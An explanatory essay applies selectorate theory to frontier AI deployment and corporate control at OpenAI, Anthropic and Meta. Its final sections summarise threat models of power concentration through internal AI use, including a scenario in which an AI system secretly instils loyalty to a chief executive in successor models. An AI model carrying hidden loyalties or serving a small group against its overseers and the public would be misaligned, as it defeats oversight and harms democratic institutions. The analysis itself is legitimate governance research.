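# Internal use versus public release of frontier AI: who controls the models and who benefits

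## The theory of winning coalitions and the ways of deploying a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and each decides whether to make its models available only to its own staff, to a few selected outside organisations, or to anyone who signs up. This decision affects who benefits from the technology and possibly who has power over the company. Political scientists have studied similar questions about governments. According to selectorate theory, a theory of how leaders stay in office, leaders who depend on few supporters reward those supporters, while leaders who depend on many find it cheaper to provide goods for everyone.

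This contrast may well not carry over to AI, because buying access to a model gives nobody a vote on who runs the company. The comparison would treat a model kept inside the company as the private reward and a model sold to millions as the good for everyone, but hardly anyone has worked it out in print beyond a few short forum posts. Wide release might spread the benefits of a model, control over it, both, or neither, and telling these apart requires a more detailed account of the theory.

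### Leaders and the people they depend on

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in the book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues had already published a full version of the model in a 2002 article, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. They assume that every leader wants to stay in office, since she must hold office to do whatever else she wants. She controls a pool of resources, spends part of it to retain her supporters, and keeps the rest for her own purposes.

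The selectorate (size S) is everyone with a formal say in who leads. The winning coalition (size W) is the members of the selectorate whose support a leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how many voters a winning coalition needs. The University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides on the theory, gives the example of a one-party state, where the party members are the selectorate and the central committee is the coalition. Under a military junta, the officers are the selectorate, and a critical group of generals and colonels is the coalition. People outside the selectorate live under the leader's policies but have no formal part in choosing her.

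Leaders can offer two kinds of reward. Private goods go only to coalition members, such as a state-granted monopoly, a kickback, or the right to shop in a hard-currency store when ordinary shops are empty. Public goods, such as the rule of law or national security, benefit everyone. Most real policies are a mixture. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take an example from the political scientist Robert Bates, who studied farm policy in African states. Government marketing boards there bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and governments kept production up with cheap loans, fertiliser and seed. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, whereas the subsidies let a government choose which farmers to help.

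### Coalition size and the mix of rewards

A simple example illustrates the main idea of the theory of winning coalitions. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs a coalition of 10, she can instead give each supporter $100, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100 supporters, each would get only $10, and they would prefer the public good. Their preference switches at a coalition of 50, where each share is $20. The leader's character and the value of the public good are the same in both cases.

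In the full model, leaders can mix the two kinds of goods, and the mix shifts gradually. Suppose a leader buys x units of public goods at price p and gives private goods worth g to each of W supporters. Her spending is px + Wg. Suppose a supporter's welfare is √x + √g, so more of either good helps, but each further unit helps less. To keep her supporters at the lowest cost, the leader wants the most welfare for each dollar.

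A further dollar of public goods buys 1/p of a unit and raises each supporter's welfare by 1/(2p√x). A further dollar of private goods, divided among W people, raises it by 1/(2W√g). At the best mix the two gains are equal, for otherwise she could shift a dollar from one use to the other and do better:

p√x = W√g

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives px/(Wg) = W/p. Spending on public goods therefore stands to spending on private goods as W stands to p, and

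share of spending on public goods = W/(W + p)

With p = 100, a leader spends about 9 per cent of the budget on public goods when the coalition has 10 members, half when it has 100, and about 99 per cent when it has 10,000. The price of 100 is only illustrative, but the reasoning is general. A unit of public goods costs p however many people enjoy it, while giving every supporter one more unit of private goods costs W, so coalition size acts as the price of private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues state the same condition for any welfare function with diminishing returns.

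### Why supporters stay loyal

The share W/(W + p) describes how a leader divides her spending. The total she must spend depends on what a rival could offer her supporters, and the size of the selectorate affects that offer.

The lecture slides from the University of Chicago give a simple version with private goods only. A leader has revenue of R, and a challenger offers to split all of it among his own coalition of W people, giving each R/W. He cannot say in advance who will be in that coalition, so each of the S members of the selectorate has a W/S chance of a place. The offer is therefore worth (W/S) × (R/W), or R/S, to each of them. The leader can keep her W supporters by paying each slightly more than R/S, which costs her slightly more than W/S of her revenue. With revenue of $1 million, a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 1,000, the challenger can promise $100,000 to each of ten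 people, but a supporter has a 1% chance of being one of them and so values the promise at $1,000. The leader can keep all ten supporters for a little over $10,000, which leaves her about $990,000.

The slides then add a single public good that everyone values at 1. A challenger, who has to appeal to people unsure of their place, includes it in his offer whenever it costs less than S. The incumbent provides it only if it costs less than W. A secure leader therefore doesn't buy goods that cost between W and S, even though they would benefit the population by more than they cost and a rival would promise them. With the coalition of 10 just described, the leader wouldn't spend $100 on a good that gives each of at least 1,000 people a dollar's worth of benefit, because the same $100 pays each supporter $10.

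Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a more demanding version in which the contest repeats indefinitely. To win, the challenger needs at least one defector from the leader's coalition. He can pay that person in full immediately, but he cannot commit to keep paying. Once in office, he learns which members of the selectorate have the most affinity with him, through friendship or ideology, and rebuilds his coalition from them. The incumbent has already chosen her coalition this way, so her supporters know they will keep their places in it.

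Let v(m) be the welfare of a coalition member when a leader spends m in the best mix, and u(m) the welfare of someone outside the coalition, who gets only the public goods. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that people give to the next period relative to the present one. A supporter who stays with the leader for good receives

v(m)/(1 − δ)

A supporter who defects receives the challenger's best first offer, and after that a W/S chance of inclusion:

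v(R) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × [(W/S) v(m) + (1 − W/S) u(m)]

The leader survives if staying is worth at least as much to supporters as defecting. This is the condition in the 2002 article, apart from a small term for personal affinity, and *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) restates the book's version in the same form. The resulting attachment to the leader is called the loyalty norm. It is strong when W/S is small, because a new leader could then easily leave out a current supporter.

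With the square-root welfare function, the condition gives the share of revenue that the leader must spend. The table shows this share for p = 100 and δ = 0.5. Like the shares above, these figures only illustrate the model.

| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | W/S | Share of spending on public goods | Share of revenue the leader must spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 9% | 47% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.0005 | 9% | 27% |
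| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 20,000,000 | 0.0005 | 99% | 98% |

When the coalition has ten members, enlarging the selectorate a thousandfold raises the share of revenue the leader keeps from 53 to 73 per cent. When the coalition has 10,000 members, the same change in W/S raises her share by only about one percentage point. A supporter who loses her place in a large coalition keeps nearly everything she had, because nearly all of it came from public goods. A leader with a low W/S can therefore secure loyalty cheaply only where the rewards of membership are mostly private, so anyone applying the theory to a new kind of organisation has to consider both W/S and how much of the reward is private.

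Patience also favours the leader. If δ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader in the table's top row can hold her coalition with about 4 per cent of revenue, because the risk of losing future rewards then outweighs the challenger's one-off payment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that this contradicts much of the literature on cooperation, in which patience usually helps.

The model also implies that people in different positions want different institutions. People outside the coalition gain whenever W grows. Existing members lose whenever S grows, and whether they favor a larger W depends on how large it already is. In the illustration, with S at 20,000, a member's welfare falls by nearly half as the coalition grows from 10 to 200, then rises slowly without returning to its starting level. Members of a very small coalition therefore have a reason to resist newcomers, regardless of what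 the leader wants.

### Tests against data on countries

The 2003 book tested the theory with regressions across many countries and years. It estimated W and S from existing indices of political institutions, chiefly the Polity IV score, and examined whether larger coalitions went with more public spending, better health and schooling, more civil liberties and less corruption. Almost all the results appeared to support the theory. The book also reported that coalition size explained the outcomes better than democracy did when the regressions included both.

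*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found a flaw in the method. Democracy and W are closely correlated (r = 0.8), so a fair test of W has to hold democracy constant. The original study instead regressed democracy on W and S and used the residuals as its control. By construction, the residuals are uncorrelated with W, so all the variation that democracy and W share is attributed to W. Clarke and Stone proved that the estimate for W is the same as if democracy were left out of the equation.

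Clarke and Stone then reran the regressions with the actual variables. In the equation for government spending as a share of GDP (2,373 observations), the coefficient on W changed from 2.32 to −4.47, meaning that larger coalitions were associated with lower spending. Of the 70 coefficients in the book's two central empirical chapters, 33 lost statistical significance or changed sign, and the original technique had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64. The book's estimate that life expectancy is about 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest was, by their calculation, more than four times too large.

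In private correspondence, the book's authors defended the technique by arguing that democracy is partly a result of coalition size. Clarke and Stone reply that ordinary regression handles this unless the errors of the two equations are correlated, in which case adding the residuals would not help either.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted Clarke and Stone's criticism of the method but rejected their conclusion. Their new tests dropped the residuals and controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size (W). Coalition size then had the predicted sign and was statistically significant for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variance than the other elements of democracy for 25 of the 31. The two sides still disagree about what to hold constant. Clarke and Stone control for democracy as a whole,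 whereas Morrow and colleagues first remove W from it, which makes sense if coalition size is part of democracy.

Measurement is a separate weakness. In the book W takes only five values and S only three, and its authors called the measures crude and primitive. Clarke and Stone also tried a measure of W/S from other research and got 10 significant results against the theory, 17 insignificant ones and 2 in its favour. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduces a finer measure, built from the V-Dem database of political institutions, and compares it with eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally fitted the data better, both across all countries and within democracies and non-democracies separately. This answers part of the complaint that W only relabels democracy.

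The evidence gives fair support to the prediction that large coalitions go with public goods, although the theory's own authors produced both favourable retests. It gives much less support to the loyalty norm. In the book's data, W and W/S are correlated at 0.99, so regressions on those data cannot separate the effect of a large coalition from that of a weak loyalty norm. All of these tests compare countries, so they offer no direct evidence about companies.

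### Objections to the model's assumptions

Other critics examine particular regimes. In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson and Gallagher (2012) studied East Asian states that began from war and poverty and had small ruling coalitions. North Korea fits the theory well because family members, party elites and military officers kept their privileges while the economy declined into famine. South Korea and Taiwan had coalitions that were arguably no larger, yet both grew quickly and spread public goods widely under authoritarian rule. China after 1978 and Vietnam after 1986 changed their economic policies without any measured change in the size of the winning coalition (W) or the selectorate (S). Hanson and Gallagher conclude that a coalition's membership and its members' preferences matter more than its size. The model cannot account for such differences because it gives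 all members of the selectorate identical tastes.

They also object to the list of public goods, which groups political freedoms with schools and clinics. The model then cannot represent a government that builds clinics while it jails opponents. Moreover, the claim that regimes with broad participation provide political rights is nearly true by definition.

Another criticism is that people outside the selectorate cannot threaten the leader in the original model, so they never give her a reason to provide public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith responded in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* by adding revolution to the model. A leader who fears an uprising can buy off potential rebels with more public goods, or suppress public goods that help rebels organise, such as freedom of assembly. Her choice depends in part on where the government's revenue comes from. Smith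 (2022) restates a related prediction that coalitions expand when leaders believe revolt is the main danger and shrink when they mainly expect a coup. Hanson and Gallagher argue that the extension does not go far enough because it still ties welfare goods to political liberties, while the governments they studied provided welfare goods and withheld political liberties.

Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, add that the theory's basic concepts become doubtful where formal rules for replacing a leader are missing or have no practical force. Without a known procedure for removing a ruler, nobody can count the people whose support she needs. They call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. An organisation with written rules of control is easier to analyse in this respect, provided the rules describe who actually decides.

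The political scientist Jessica Weeks challenges the loyalty norm in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She argues that members of a small coalition do not always fall with their leader, because many owe their position to seniority or competence and have power bases of their own. They therefore lose less by defecting than the theory implies, and a leader has to give them more to keep their support.

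Zeilberger questions the assumption that supporters are safe with the incumbent. Stalin, Mao and Idi Amin all purged their inner circles. If supporters are as unsure of their future under the present leader as under a rival, the incumbent loses her advantage and must match the rival's offer in full. In Zeilberger's example, the coalition has 300 members in a selectorate of 10,000, and public goods also raise tax revenue. A leader whose supporters feel secure buys about 352 units of public goods, gives each supporter about 43 units of private goods and keeps roughly 20,780 for herself. If supporters feel equally insecure under both contenders, she buys about 602 units, gives each supporter about 52 and keeps nothing. Oddly, coalition members who escape a purge do better than if there had been no threat of one. The effect of insecurity fades as coalitions grow.

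The allocation formula still holds as a statement about costs, but these objections limit what anyone can infer from it. Private rewards are cheap when the coalition is small. Whether members accept them in return for their support depends on what they want, what else they could do, and how much they trust the person offering the rewards.

### Three ways of deploying a model

The theory's proponents also apply it to organisations other than states. In *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a recorded Harvard Growth Lab talk, the speaker describes every organisation as a set of nested groups and gives shareholders, who vote on a company's leaders, as an example of a selectorate. An AI company's coalition is harder to identify, since employees, investors and suppliers may all have some hold over its leaders.

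*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. The definition adapts a passage of the International AI Safety Report, which contrasts internal deployment with external deployment "either publicly or to private customers". External deployment can be either partner-only access, where the developer selects outside organisations to use the model, or mass deployment, where the developer releases the model as a product that the general public can use.

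Internal use, partner-only access and mass deployment each have a current example. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics" (October 2026) but has not released the model that produced them, so outsiders can read its output but cannot use it. For partner-only access, "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" (Axios, September 2026) reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. Anthropic also restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview. The ordinary version of Astra, which refuses advanced cyber requests, is an example of mass deployment. OpenAI announced it for ChatGPT subscribers in "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026).

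One model can thus fall under two headings at once, one for some of its capabilities and another for others. All three forms of deployment concern only the use of a model, which means giving it tasks within set limits. Directing a model means deciding how it is trained, what its limits are and who may use it, none of which a ChatGPT subscription allows.

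## Who can remove an AI company's leaders or withhold what they need

A ChatGPT subscriber cannot direct the model, but she would have some power over the people who do if they needed her support to keep their positions. An AI company's directors and some of its shareholders have a formal say in who leads it. Other people have no vote, but they have leverage because they can withhold something the leaders need, such as labour, chips or revenue.

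### How the theory treats companies

*Holding On To Power* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2024), an excerpt from *The Dictator's Handbook*, applies the theory to listed companies. The selectorate is the shareholders, who may number in the millions. The winning coalition is the board of directors and a few senior managers, often no more than 10 to 15 people. Private goods are salaries, perks and stock options. Public goods are dividends and a rising share price, which benefit every shareholder. The scheme does not include customers. Because the coalition is tiny compared with the selectorate, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect most chief executives to buy loyalty cheaply and have wide discretion.

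Their main example is Carly Fiorina, who became chief executive of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard in 1999. She inherited a board of 14 that included founders' relatives who held large stakes, and within two years it had shrunk to 10. She then merged the company with a rival, Compaq, although two sons of the founders, Walter Hewlett and David Woodley Packard, opposed the deal. The merger brought five Compaq directors onto a board of 11. In 2004 directors' pay roughly doubled, to between $200,000 and $220,000, while the dividend stayed at 32 cents a share.

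The board removed Fiorina on 8 February 2005, even though a smaller board, new allies and higher pay for directors should have made her safer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute her removal to directors with large shareholdings, who cared more about the share price than about their fees. The price had fallen from about $53 just before her appointment to about $20. A director with a million shares would have lost about $33 million, which an extra $100,000 a year in fees could not make up for.

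This explains why large shareholders opposed her but not why the board acted when it did. *Board Leadership Successions at Hewlett-Packard* (2016), a teaching case from the business school INSEAD, notes that the share price was rising and results were improving when she lost her job. Hewlett and Packard had also left the board by then. Her dismissal is better evidence that chief executives depend on their directors than of why directors turn against them.

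### The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

A dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 allows a test of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's scheme, although they do not discuss AI developers. The company was then controlled by a non-profit board of six people, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Investors could not vote on directors. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars and supplied OpenAI's computing power, but it had no seat on the board. In the theory's terms, the selectorate had six members, and any four of them could remove the leader.

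On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Brockman resigned the same day. Staff and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

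On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat. Fortune (2026) attributes the reversal to the staff's threat.

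The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the dismissal last. The employees had no vote, but without them the company could no longer have built anything. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible, because they could continue similar work together there with plenty of computing power. This fits Jessica Weeks's objection to the loyalty norm, that some supporters have power bases of their own. Many employees also owned equity and expected a chance to sell some of it, so the letter may reflect financial interest as well as loyalty to Altman.

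The original theory does not cover this outcome, because it draws the winning coalition from the selectorate, and OpenAI's staff were not in the selectorate. Altman needed the staff, but treating their leverage as a separate source of power is clearer than counting them as members. If enough leverage made someone a member, "selectorate" would no longer mean people with a formal say.

About 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time. They had no vote and could not easily use what leverage they had, because a boycott would have required millions of strangers to act within days. The staff needed a few hundred signatures from colleagues. The episode is weaker evidence about the effect of slower pressure, such as a gradual loss of subscribers.

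### Voting control in late 2026

OpenAI still has a board that ordinary shareholders do not choose. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints these directors and can remove them. At the time of the change Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of the company and the Foundation about 26 per cent, but Microsoft's larger stake did not let it choose the board. Staff and other investors owned the rest. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI does not plan to list on a stock exchange before 2027.

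Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. On 20 November, it announced that it had completed its offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a pre-listing version of the prospectus, sets out five classes of share, of which the public could buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
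|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Together, 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
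| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five members, none with a financial interest in the company. They include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes a design in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trust now elects four of seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and the sitting trustees choose new ones.

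Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, where the founders can outvote everyone else. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, judging by the shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. According to the filing, Class A investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Lichtenberg notes an exception when most of the founders cannot agree, in which case their share of the vote is divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

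Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has only one of the seven votes inside Founder LLC, so his own shares don't secure his position. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss him directly, because it exercises its power through the directors it elects. If the board decides by simple majority, removing him takes four votes, so the Trust's four directors could do it without the founders' consent, but only if they all agreed.

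The Trust can also replace directors who resist, but Zinner mentions an additional approval requirement for one of the Trust's four seats. Without that seat, the Trust and the founders would have three directors each, so the requirement could determine who wins a conflict between them.

The theory's account of loyalty fits the trustees poorly. A chief executive cannot give them shares for their support, because they must have no financial stake in the company, and nobody outside the Trust can vote them out. Their support presumably depends more on whether they think he is serving the company's stated mission. They might also hesitate to act if they expected the staff to respond as OpenAI's did.

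Anthropic's employees have some formal power through Class E shares. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, Anthropic has formalized a version of the power that OpenAI's staff used without any formal right. Unlike the Trust's share, the Class E and Class F shares can expire. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, they disappear after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days.

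Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns less than 15 per cent of the company's shares, but his carry extra votes that give him more than half of the total, so the other shareholders cannot remove him even if they all vote together. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Zuckerberg still needs engineers, chip suppliers and advertisers, who can make his job harder but cannot remove him.

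### Suppliers, governments and customers

Frontier developers cannot do without the enormous amounts of computing power they rent or buy from suppliers. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. By Zvi's account, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and a year at that pace would bring in slightly less than the amount due.

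Several suppliers are also owners and lenders. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, both in Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. Neither is therefore effectively part of the selectorate, the group that chooses the company's leaders. Their contracts give them more influence than their shares do. Zinner describes terms that set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which delivery milestones trigger payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Google, for instance, had offered another $20 billion subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that remained after it bought shares in November.

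As Zinner cautions, these terms are not evidence that a supplier has used them to influence Anthropic's decisions. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would also hurt itself. Zvi quotes Anthropic's plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them. At the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth around $200 billion. Suppliers in this position probably have more influence over the terms on which a company grows than over who runs it.

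Governments can set legal conditions for these companies and withhold contracts or permission, though they have no vote in them. OpenAI negotiated its 2025 restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged it in court. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to remove its limits on military uses of Claude or lose a $200 million contract.

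The government later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep defence contractors from using a company's products. A federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a summary of the case in *Anthropic IPO Preview* by the investment site AllMind. The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of the year. The designation threatened much more of that revenue because it could affect what other customers bought, and the ruling limited the government's leverage over those sales.

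Business customers can take their money elsewhere, and the largest matter a great deal. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none provided more than 10 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Individual subscribers can leave too, but losing one makes no noticeable difference. None of these customers has a formal say in who leads the company.

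### Using a model and directing it

A user might still have some power, because her instructions partly control what the model does. She can ask Claude to write a program, reject the result and ask for a different one. But other people have already trained the model and restricted it.

At Anthropic, the Trust and the founders elect the board, which supervises management, and executives and staff decide how to train, deploy, price and moderate Claude, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees have a formal say over the company's leadership but no authority over daily management or strategy, so they cannot order a change to the model. An engineer who helps train Claude may have no say in who sits on the board.

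The developer's staff first choose the training data and the behaviour that training rewards, which shape what the model can do and how it tends to respond. The developer also sets rules for what customers may do with the model and can suspend customers who break them. It then decides which versions to offer, at what price, and with which default settings.

Many people reach a model through another business, known as an operator, which builds a product on it and writes standing instructions for it. An airline might tell its assistant to discuss only bookings, so the assistant would refuse to help a passenger with a tax return, though the same model would help her in a general chat product. The airline could lift that restriction, but neither the airline nor the passenger could authorise the model to help make a nerve agent, because the developer forbids it.

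Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe this order of authority. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above an operator's instructions, and an operator's instructions above a user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets operators narrow or widen what users may do within limits that Anthropic sets. It also gives users some protection against operators. For example, an airline cannot have Claude claim to be human when a passenger sincerely asks whether it is. But Anthropic chose these protections, and users have no vote on whether it keeps them.

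The developer can also change what a user gets even if the user's instructions stay the same. Tech Trenches, a newsletter whose author works with coding agents every day, describes such a change in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how much work the model does before it answers, from high to medium. It announced the change only in a notice inside the product and kept the setting at medium until 7 April. The author also disliked one new model and went back to the previous one, which he could do only because Anthropic still offered it.

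Users influence models indirectly. Developers study what people ask for, collect ratings of answers and may train on conversations, so the habits of millions of users can affect the next version. But the developer decides which data to collect and how much weight to give it. Users have more control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Someone with the skill and hardware can retrain their own copy and remove its restrictions, but they still have no say over what the original developer builds next.

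In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish four things people mean by the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading its profits more widely, and giving more people influence over how society governs it. They warn against treating wider access as the whole of democratisation, since progress on one of the four need not bring progress on the others.

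Claude subscribers can use the model but get no share of Anthropic's profits. Class A shareholders have a claim on those profits, with almost no influence over the company. Operators can adapt Claude for their own products but have no part in choosing Anthropic's directors. Adding millions of subscribers would greatly widen use without changing who formally controls the company.

Users are therefore not in the selectorate in the strict sense, and they cannot be in the winning coalition either. This rules out the most direct application of the theory to AI. A million new subscribers would not increase W, the size of the winning coalition, so the formula W/(W + p) gives no reason to expect the company to spend more on goods for everyone.

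An analogy between users and citizens has to rest on users' leverage over a company's leaders. Leaders may serve many customers because they need the revenue and could lose it. This leverage is weaker than a vote. It depends on spending, so a company that spends $10 million a year has far more of it than someone with a $20 monthly subscription. It gives leaders no reason to consider people who will never pay, and customers who leave cannot choose who runs the company next.

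The effect of lost revenue also depends on who controls the company. At Hewlett-Packard, poor results hurt directors who owned shares and could dismiss the chief executive. At Meta, poor results would reduce Zuckerberg's wealth but not his votes. At Anthropic, the trustees who elect most of the board have no financial interest in the company, so losing customers would probably affect its leaders first by making it harder for them to pay for computing power.

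## What changes when a model is used only inside the company

A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue the model would earn, but can still sell older ones. In return, its staff have a tool that nobody else can use. Stix and colleagues argue that companies will value this tool most for AI research, and that they could gain a great deal of power with it before anyone outside noticed. In their account, a few people decide what the model works on, its output speeds up development of the next model, and the company's lead grows. There was little public evidence for any of this when they wrote in 2025, but an outside organisation has since measured part of it at Anthropic.

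### From internal use to a growing lead

When a company uses a model only internally, its own managers decide what the copies work on. If it sold the model, customers would decide this for many of the copies, within limits the company sets. Stix and colleagues call the staff's access to the model "privileged access" and its use for the company's most valuable work "privileged application." They say the internal version may also have different safeguards and permissions from a public one. They knew of no public evidence on how carefully companies check the models they use this way.

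AI research is an especially valuable use of a model because skilled researchers are the scarcest labour a developer has. A model that does part of their job helps the company find better training methods sooner. Those methods produce a better model, which can take over more of the research. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading companies find it easiest to extend their lead. They also think companies may cut back on external deployment to protect that lead. Rivals can learn what is possible from a public model, and computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for experiments.

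Faster research widens a company's lead only if rivals speed up less. Suppose two companies start level and each normally gains 15 points a year on some index of capability. If internal models double one company's pace, it leads by 15 points after a year, but if they double the pace of both, neither leads. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and least at Google DeepMind. Such differences could widen a lead, though this is one person's estimate and covers only engineering.

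Outsiders usually learn what a model can do when the company releases it, and many safety policies also concentrate on testing before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticises such policies. It compares this kind of testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main risk is to the customer. A frontier model can be dangerous while only the developer's staff are using it, so a test just before release may come too late.

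Company rules do not necessarily fill this gap. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the compliance framework that supplements the company's main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports the complaint and a reply from Dario Amodei, who listed costly safety measures the company had taken. One was delaying its Mythos model, but delaying a public release does not stop staff from using a model.

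According to Stix and colleagues, the worst case is an "intelligence explosion" inside one company, in which AI rapidly and repeatedly improves itself. This could give the company enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. Secrecy would make this harder to prevent because legislators and courts cannot respond to something they do not know about. The scenario leaves open who within the company would hold the power.

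### Exclusive access and replaceable staff

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Two of its arguments also apply to control of a company.

Exclusive access means that only one small group can use the most capable models. Executives could cite security or productivity as reasons to restrict a model to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Because the copies would work day and night, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. An executive with sole access would have far more help with strategy, persuasion and hacking than anyone trying to restrain her.

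A model used only inside a company can still be available to most of its staff. At Anthropic, most employees have been able to use successive internal models, so many people there know what the models can do and could object to how executives use them. If executives limited access to a few people, most of those employees would know much less.

Forethought also argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove a constraint on power by replacing people with systems loyal to a single leader. Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that they could not run the company without its employees.

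In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but management persuades the company that these would reduce productivity. The system therefore carries out harmful instructions as long as they are legal. For example, it might give the next generation of models a secret loyalty to the chief executive. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and no human engineer would be left in the process to notice.

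Forethought says all this would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It also expects companies to face pressure to build systems that follow the law and ethical norms as well as their leaders' orders. An AI workforce that refused improper orders would limit what executives could do. How well this worked would depend on the system's training, which company leaders control unless someone else can inspect or veto their decisions.

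### When leaders need fewer people

The formula W/(W + p), the share of spending that goes to public goods, gives a rough idea of what replacing staff might do. Employees without a formal say in who leads are outside the winning coalition, so applying the formula to them extends the theory. The calculation still works because it assumes only that a leader must keep a certain number of people satisfied and tries to do so at the lowest cost.

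Suppose a chief executive needs 500 employees, and automation reduces this number to 20. Public goods here are benefits that also reach people outside the company, such as careful safety testing, while private goods are pay and shares. With p = 100, the proportion of spending that goes to public goods falls from 500/600 (83 per cent) to 20/120 (17 per cent).

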